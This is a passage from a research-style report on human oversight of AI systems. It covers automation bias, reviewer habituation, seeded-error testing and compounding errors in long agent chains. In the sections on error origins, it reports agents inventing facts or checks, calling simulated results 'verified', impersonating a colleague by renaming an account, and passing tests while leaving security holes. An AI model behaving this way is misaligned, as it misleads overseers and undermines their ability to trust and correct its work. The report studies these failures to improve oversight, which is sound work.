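Researchers have studied different causes of missed rare targets. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse changes in how much evidence people require before they report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the images and, as their title states, attribute most misses to mind wandering. Telling officers to object more readily could address the first cause, but it wouldn't help an officer who is thinking about something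 else.

Using AI to sort cases also changes how common errors are. If a system puts the most suspicious mammograms on a separate list, cancer is more common on that list than in screening overall. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may unconsciously change how readily radiologists report a cancer. By the same reasoning, people reading the remaining mammograms might miss more of the few cancers among them.

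### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer can tell faulty drafts from sound ones and how much evidence the reviewer requires before objecting. It represents the reviewer's impression of how wrong each draft looks as a number. It assumes that the numbers for sound drafts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The numbers for faulty drafts have the same distribution, except that their mean is a higher value called d′ ("d-prime").

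The reviewer flags a draft if its number exceeds a threshold t. This gives

share of errors caught = Φ(d′ − t)

share of sound drafts flagged = Φ(−t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Ability is d′, and willingness to object depends on t.

Suppose an officer has a d′ of 2. The neutral threshold is halfway between the two averages, at t = 1, where the officer catches Φ(1) = 84% of errors and wrongly flags Φ(−1) = 16% of sound drafts. If errors are so rare that the officer's threshold rises to t = 2, the officer catches Φ(0) = 50% of errors and wrongly flags Φ(−2) ≈ 2% of sound drafts, even though the officer's ability hasn't changed.

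The table applies these rates to 1,000 drafts, 10 of them faulty.

| | Neutral threshold (t = 1) | Higher threshold (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | about 8 | 5 |
| Errors missed | about 2 | 5 |
| Sound drafts flagged | about 157 | about 23 |

At the neutral threshold, the officer raises about 19 groundless objections for every error caught, so it is understandable that the officer starts to object less. If a missed error and a false flag were equally bad, the threshold with the fewest mistakes overall would be

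t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′

where p is the share of drafts that are faulty. With p at 1%, t is about 3.3, and the officer would catch only about 10% of the errors.

But a wrong refusal usually harms an applicant far more than a second look burdens the office. If missing an error is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold at the same 1% is again 1. The office can therefore encourage a lower threshold by making clear that it accepts false flags and by giving officers time to deal with them.

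The office needs both rates to find out whether ability or threshold has changed. Suppose an officer catches half the errors. If the officer flags 2% of sound drafts, the formulas give a d′ of about 2, so the problem is a high threshold. If the officer flags 16%, d′ is only 1, and the officer has trouble telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

Real impressions may not follow these distributions. Ability also depends on what the officer looks at. An officer who doesn't open the file has no evidence of an error visible only in the file, so their d′ for that error is zero, whatever their skill.

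### Following wrong advice

Evidence on automation bias comes mainly from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists received suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

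| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions but did not compare either with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones misleading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use make errors far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

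In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The absence of a prompt seems to have reassured them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

Experience may protect people against AI errors in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings "unremarkable" without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 "unremarkable" in both conditions.

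Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received language-model advice with deliberate errors in half its cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group whose advice was unaltered. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect. In another experiment, the same wrong advice made physicians less accurate by about the same amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

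Reviewers who are prone to automation bias can still do better with an AI system than without it. In a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to cancer screening with or without AI support, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

People can also rely on AI too little. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who couldn't and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test why those with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

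### Colonoscopy after AI

Loss of skill shows only when people work without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used it.

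The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the association. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though they were too rare for a firm comparison.

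In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raises several objections. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The centres may also have changed other working practices at the same time. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

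A later study found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
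|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often after they stopped using the AI than before they started, five found them more often, and two stayed about the same. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

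The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using the system. Even if it does, officers who use an assistant every day could still be affected when they have to work without it during an outage.

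A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents this result as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve naturally over a three-year study, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which someone else reviews and approves, comments on or sends back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. The reviews came from 400 people who had each done at least ten. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the late half.

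The change was larger between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' records. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median size of the pull requests hardly changed. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

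Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would have the same effects, since it gives a reviewer less to criticise. The agents received updates during the period, and the study has no direct measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They argue against a general improvement in the code because approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. Even so, experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent.

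The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is probably waiting, so the figure doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

### Approving an agent's commands

Testing reviewers with known errors avoids uncertainty about the quality of the work they review. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The share that the company's classifier blocked stayed about the same throughout the session.

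This looks like a vigilance decrement, but complacency or the rarity of dangerous commands could also explain the fall. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so readers can't calculate whether d′ fell or the threshold for rejecting a command rose.

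Some approval prompts contain too little information for even an attentive person to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without review, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. More vigilance wouldn't help unless the user opened the script.

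### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports two trends that seem to point in opposite directions. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

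Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, as users gain experience. Its August figures partly support this interpretation. Users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may therefore be saving their attention for more important decisions, although people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they noticed a danger.

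The same data could reflect a decline in checking. Someone who no longer receives prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if people notice fewer problems. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. An interruption also doesn't always mean that someone caught an error, since 32% supplied missing context or corrections and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are self-selected and may have trusted the agent from the start.

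Neither rate measures how many harmful actions people stopped. To measure that, a company could plant the same simulated dangerous actions in sessions with and without automatic approval, and count how many of those actions people stopped before they would have taken effect. The answer probably depends on the action. Interrupting the agent a minute later is soon enough if it has edited a file that the user can restore, but too late if it has emailed a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions on its API are irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would produce few prompts.

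### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

The office can measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches by planting known ones, called seeded errors. Airport X-ray machines do this by adding fake weapons to images of real bags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends the same for AI agents and treats missed errors as direct evidence of degraded judgement, though they show a decline only if the reviewer used to catch more.

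The benefits office could proceed as follows:

1. Collect errors the assistant has really made, such as an outdated household size or a missing exemption.
2. Put each error into a realistic draft with a matching file, and have an experienced officer confirm that the file reveals it.
3. Insert these drafts at random points in the working day, along with drafts that the office knows are sound.
4. Record whether the officer flags each draft, how long the officer spends on it and which documents the officer opens.
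5. Tell the officer afterwards which drafts were tests.
6. Calculate the share of errors caught and the share of sound drafts flagged, and compare them by hour of the shift and type of error.

Suppose officers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.078

or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes 400 seeded errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the office needs about 290 in each period.

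An officer who reviews 100 drafts a day, one of them seeded, would need 100 working days to produce the first result. Twenty officers together would need five days, but their combined result would not describe any one officer.

Seeded errors must also be clear-cut, because if experts can't agree that a draft is wrong, a reviewer who passes it hasn't necessarily missed anything. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52.

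### Second reviews, override rates and reading time

A blind second review, in which another officer judges the same draft without knowing the first officer's verdict, measures how well reviewers catch real errors. Suppose officer A finds 24 errors in a batch, officer B finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. A caught 16 of B's 20, or 80%. If A also caught 80% of all the errors, the batch contained 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 errors. Together the officers found 28, so they both missed about two.

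This estimate assumes that an error A misses is no harder for B to find than any other. In practice, both tend to miss the same difficult errors, especially if both read the assistant's persuasive draft first, so the real number of missed errors is higher than estimated. Having the second officer decide the case from the file, without seeing the draft, reduces this problem but takes longer. It also tests whether officers can still do the work unaided, which seeding errors in AI drafts can't do.

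The office already records the override rate, the share of drafts that officers change or reject, so tracking it requires no extra work. But the rate can fall either because officers have stopped reading the drafts or because the assistant has improved, so a sudden fall is a reason to plant more errors and check whether officers catch them.

Reading time is most informative when it is very short, because nobody can compare a letter with six documents in eight seconds. A long time proves little, because the officer may have left the desk. Records of which documents the officer opened are better evidence, but an officer can open a payslip without reading it.

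### Objections to seeded errors

Planting errors to test reviewers makes errors more common, and reviewers miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. Suppose 1% of drafts contain real errors, and the office adds enough drafts with planted errors to bring the total to 6%. An officer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who set the threshold for flagging drafts to minimize total mistakes would then catch about 35% of errors instead of 10%. The measured rate would overstate how well officers caught errors before the test.

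This matters less if the office keeps planting errors permanently, because 6% is then normal and the measured rate reflects actual working conditions. The extra alertness might even be useful, but the experiments give only weak grounds for expecting an improvement. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the prevalence effect as particularly stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. The office should at least keep the share of seeded errors constant, because the effect of changing it could be mistaken for a change in the officers.

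Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded errors, perhaps because the applicants' names seem invented or the same mistake keeps appearing. They would then catch the seeded errors and miss the real ones. The office can check for this by asking officers who aren't taking part to pick out the seeded drafts from a mixed pile. It can also compare the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch with the share of real errors they catch, estimated from blind second reviews.

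The most serious risk is that a seeded error reaches a real applicant. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. The office can get similar protection by using fictitious applicants and having a program stop every seeded letter from being sent, whatever the officer decides. If a person had to remove the letters afterwards, the protection would depend on the kind of attention the test is supposed to measure.

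Officers may resent secret tests, so the office can tell them that it plants errors without revealing which drafts contain them. If the office punishes every miss, officers can protect themselves by flagging almost everything. The office would be able to detect this because they would flag a larger share of the drafts it knows are sound.

### What counts as effective oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risks. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer's signature alone doesn't make oversight effective.

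Their framework distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person finds faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. In what they call synergy, a person rejects bad outputs and trusts good ones well enough that the two together do better than either alone. The physicians who couldn't match GPT-4 fell short of synergy, even if they caught some of its mistakes.

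The framework also separates work from its oversight, and considers the people, technology and organisation involved in each. In the benefits office, the people who examine results over days or weeks would plant errors and compare catch rates, because an officer can't notice the errors they have missed.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control if it makes people responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An officer with 30 seconds to review each file is in that position.

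Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which generally include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. These systems must be supplied in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output.

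These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits decisions, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

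## Compounding errors in chains of steps

A compounding error is an early mistake that later steps build on. For example, the benefits assistant took a household size of one from last year's form. An officer can read a letter carefully and still approve a mistake that the assistant made twenty steps earlier.

Long chains also fail simply because every step is another chance to make a mistake. If the assistant mistypes the appeal deadline at step 40, that error doesn't come from the wrong household size. This is repeated risk rather than compounding, and a check on step 40 can catch it. But once the household size is wrong, checks on the later steps will pass, because each of those steps is correct given its input.

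### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps fail independently, and any error ruins the result. The chance of success is then pⁿ. With 100 steps at 99% each, that chance is about 37%. If the system catches and repairs 80% of its errors, the share of steps with a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

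Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps, H, at which the chance of success falls to s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the whole chain without an error falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it falls to 50% after about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the model can complete chains ten times as long with the same chance of success.

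### What earlier errors do to later steps

Real steps aren't independent, partly because agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read a sample of agent transcripts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that newer models were markedly better than a 2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

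Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit for that turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

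To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Making the models larger didn't help, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply.

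When a model's first error makes later errors more likely, assuming that errors are independent can lead to an underestimate of how many runs are perfect. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first error and 5% afterwards. The chance of a perfect 100-step run is still 37%, because it depends only on the rate before the first error. But the average number of errors per run is about 2.5, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%, so there is more to repair. Someone who knew only the average accuracy, about 97.5% per step, and assumed that errors were independent would predict that just 8% of runs are perfect.

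### A half-life for AI agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by the time a human needs for them. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then halves with every further horizon:

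chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, though he compared them by eye and called for a formal test. The fit suggested to him that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The curve for humans fell more slowly. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

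Later analysis changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve describes the data better. This curve adds a shape parameter, k:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table shows what the two curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

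| | Constant hazard | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Task length with 90% success | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Task length with 99% success | 51 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |

METR estimated this model's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which is between the two predictions. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant hazard rate would make them about three times shorter. At 99% reliability, the Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Ord calls this uncertainty crucial because many organisations need that level of reliability.

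An apparent decline in hazard doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 240 minutes, and the hazard within each task is constant. Average success is then 55% on one-hour tasks and 38% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared the same constant hazard, success on two-hour tasks would be only 30% (55% squared). The hazard therefore seems to decline, but only because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve, however precisely measured, can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

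Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations, because runs of one task tend to have the same outcome if tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's data, all runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao's reanalysis of the repeated runs found no evidence of a declining hazard, and for five leading models in the older data it pointed to a rising one. Both results assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

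Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple sums by comparing success on the same steps in shorter and longer tasks. An open model, Qwen3-8B, got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The longer list of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. These are small models doing sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents doing real work. But if steps become harder merely because the task is longer, we need a record of where each run first went wrong to tell whether errors are compounding, because a curve of success against task length isn't enough.

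### A chain that looks better as it gets worse

Pandey describes an automated pipeline that had to identify a client from partial details. The first step confidently chose someone else's nearly identical record. The second fetched the profile for that record, and the third applied the risk rules to it. Every step passed its own validation checks, but the final output was coherent and entirely wrong.

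The pipeline made this mistake repeatedly for clients whose details resembled someone else's. These clients were a small group, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and nobody noticed unusual spikes in the decisions for several days. The case illustrates how the failure works, but Pandey gives no counts to show how common it is.

Pandey calls this the coherence illusion. Each step adds material that agrees with the original mistake, so the file looks better supported as it grows, even though it contains no new evidence. Suppose 5% of record matches are wrong and five later checks all pass. If each check had an independent 50% chance of exposing a wrong match, the chance that the match is wrong would fall to about 0.2%. But if the checks only test whether later steps are consistent with the chosen record, they pass whether or not the match is right, and the chance stays at 5%. If a benefits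 officer finds "household of two" in the assistant's notes, calculation and draft, that is only one piece of evidence, because all three rely on the same record.

### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In the main set of runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through. Errors became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, though in one run the gap was 126 steps. In 42% of all the runs, the error began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In another 26%, it began when an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it hadn't carried out.

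In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, they had received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that its distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it had found as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief.

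In another trace that Wang and colleagues discuss, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

The study includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and the researchers haven't yet measured its agreement with human annotators. They did compare its answers with existing human labels for 88 runs. Claude's answer was within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs, and when the two differed, Claude usually placed the error earlier.

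Adding a reviewer to the chain may not help if the reviewer relies on the same incomplete checks. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent systems write or repair security-sensitive code. Among 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 in which the code passed the functional tests but left or added a security hole. In about half of these, the agent omitted a necessary protection. One repair was meant to stop outsiders from running commands on a computer. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

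Some systems had reviewing agents, which didn't stop these 170 failures. The count excludes holes that reviewers caught and repaired, so it doesn't measure how many failures they prevented. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models would probably omit fewer protections, but tests with only harmless inputs would still miss the holes that remain.

### Checking each step and recording its sources

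The most direct defence is to check intermediate results before later steps use them. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) calls such checks contracts. A contract is a rule that a program can test on one step or on the trace so far, for example that the agent must verify the facts before any action with outside effects. The program reports the first step that breaks a rule, which is more useful than reporting only that the run failed. A contract could require the household size to match the newest document, for instance. The paper describes the method but reports no test results.

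Checking every step multiplies false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, 87% of flawless 100-step runs will be flagged at least once. It is therefore better to check the few results that many later steps depend on, such as the applicant's identity, household size and income.

Finding those results requires a record of which step used which result. Each entry lists the documents and earlier entries it drew on. When the office discovers that the household size is wrong, it can follow the record forward and redo only the steps that used it. Paduraru and colleagues also propose using such a record to measure the share of claims that lack supporting evidence and the share that both lack evidence and influenced a later step. If a run makes 20 claims, 4 of them lack support and 3 of those influenced later steps, the shares are 20% and 15%. The second share is the better guide to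 compounding, since an unsupported claim does less damage if no later step uses it.

The table shows how many of the 95 failed runs each control would have reached, as judged by Wang and colleagues' annotator. Most runs count under several controls.

| Control | Runs reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 70 |
| Explicit statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 64 |
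| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 41 |
| Rule for stopping a run that makes no progress | 38 |
| Record of the source of every stored fact | 36 |
| Human review | 31 |
| Tests of the result | 20 |

These are opinions about what would have helped, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A judge with access to the evidence might still have ignored it, as the agents did. Recording sources was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more runs than any other control, mainly because a rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked invented ones. That rule wouldn't have prevented the mistaken refusal, because last year's form is a genuine source, so the record would also have to show the form's date.

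### Carrying uncertainty forward

A step can pass on a confidence estimate along with its answer. Suppose the assistant assigns a 60% probability to its choice of which of two records belongs to the applicant, and each of the next three steps is 95% reliable when its input is right. If a wrong record always leads to a wrong decision, the decision has a 0.6 × 0.95³ ≈ 51% chance of being right. A system that reports only the last step's confidence would report 95%.

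Pandey's method flags a run when a step with confidence below a chosen threshold passes its result on, then averages the confidence of all later steps. A high average is a warning that the doubt has disappeared without anyone resolving it. For example, with a threshold of 0.7 and step confidences of 0.6, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, the method flags the run and gives a later average of 0.95.

But this method would probably have missed Pandey's case, because the first step chose the wrong record with high confidence. Confidence is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence are correct. An office can test this on cases with known answers. The test should include plenty of near-duplicates, because a system that is well calibrated on average may still be overconfident on those.

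### Going back and replaying

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state. When a check fails, the system rolls back to the last good copy and retries from there. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a perfect check runs after every ten. About 90% of ten-step blocks succeed the first time, so the system needs about 111 steps on average to finish correctly. With a single check at the end, it would need about 273, because it would have to repeat the whole chain after each failure. The calculation assumes that each new attempt fails independently of the last.

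Returning an agent to a checkpoint often doesn't fix an error, because an agent that goes back with the same plan may repeat the same mistake. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have fixed the problem in 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have gone wrong again. In Zhao's experiment, restarting the second half of the chain from the correct halfway value brought the error rate back to that of a short task. However, that value was known to be correct, and the value saved at an ordinary checkpoint may not be.

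Rollback also can't undo what has happened outside the agent. If the assistant has paid an applicant, restoring its earlier state doesn't return the money, and it may pay again. Ordinary software prevents a second payment by giving each request an identifier and refusing duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes its request from scratch each time, so the second may not match the first. The benefits office can avoid this by issuing the identifier outside the model and tying it to the claim.

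Replay with one step changed tests whether a suspected error caused the failure:

1. Take the trace of the failed run and correct the suspected step, for instance by changing the household size from two to three.
2. Run the rest of the task again from that point.
3. Replay the uncorrected version from the same point as well, because the outcome may vary by chance.
4. Compare how often each version succeeds.

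If the uncorrected version succeeds 20% of the time and the corrected one 50%, about 36 replays of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The programs the agent calls must also respond realistically. Recorded responses work until the agent requests something in the corrected run that it didn't request in the original, such as the income limit for three people. After that, the office needs a working copy of the rules database.

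### Planting faults in a run

A tester can check how a chain handles mistakes by planting a known fault, such as an out-of-date record, and watching whether later steps detect it, contain it or build on it. This is similar to seeding errors to measure whether a reviewer catches them. Paduraru and colleagues suggest planting faults where the agent connects to outside services, document searches and stored memory.

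Faults like these occur naturally. In another case from Pandey, a profile service began to time out, and the system around it filled in old or default values instead of reporting an error. The records had the right format but lacked important fields. The next step applied its rules as if the records were complete and wrongly approved some requests, and the logs showed no failures. A tester could have exposed this in advance by making the service time out on purpose.

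Planted faults can be misleadingly easy to find. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that detect agent failures, set five conditions for using them as evidence:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. Nobody can detect it merely from traces left by the planting.
3. Runs with and without the fault otherwise look alike.
4. The label doesn't depend on any detector.
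5. People confirm that it is a real fault.

The researchers exclude both sets of their own planted faults from their main results because neither set qualified. In the first set, the editing left a mark that a simple program detected perfectly. They built the second set to remove that mark, but couldn't establish whether it met the first three conditions. People haven't yet validated either set.

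### How well detectors find the faulty step

Much of the research on diagnosing agents relies on two collections of failed runs. One of them, MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to the summary in Liu's *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 42% of the failures in an early set of more than 200 traces were specification problems, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were verification failures.

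A MAST label describes the visible failure, which may not show where to intervene. Wang and colleagues' annotator labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification", but the errors had five kinds of origin. In 16 runs an agent had made a wrong decision, in 16 it had invented something, and in 6 the agents had received a garbled task. A verifier would have needed different evidence for each kind.

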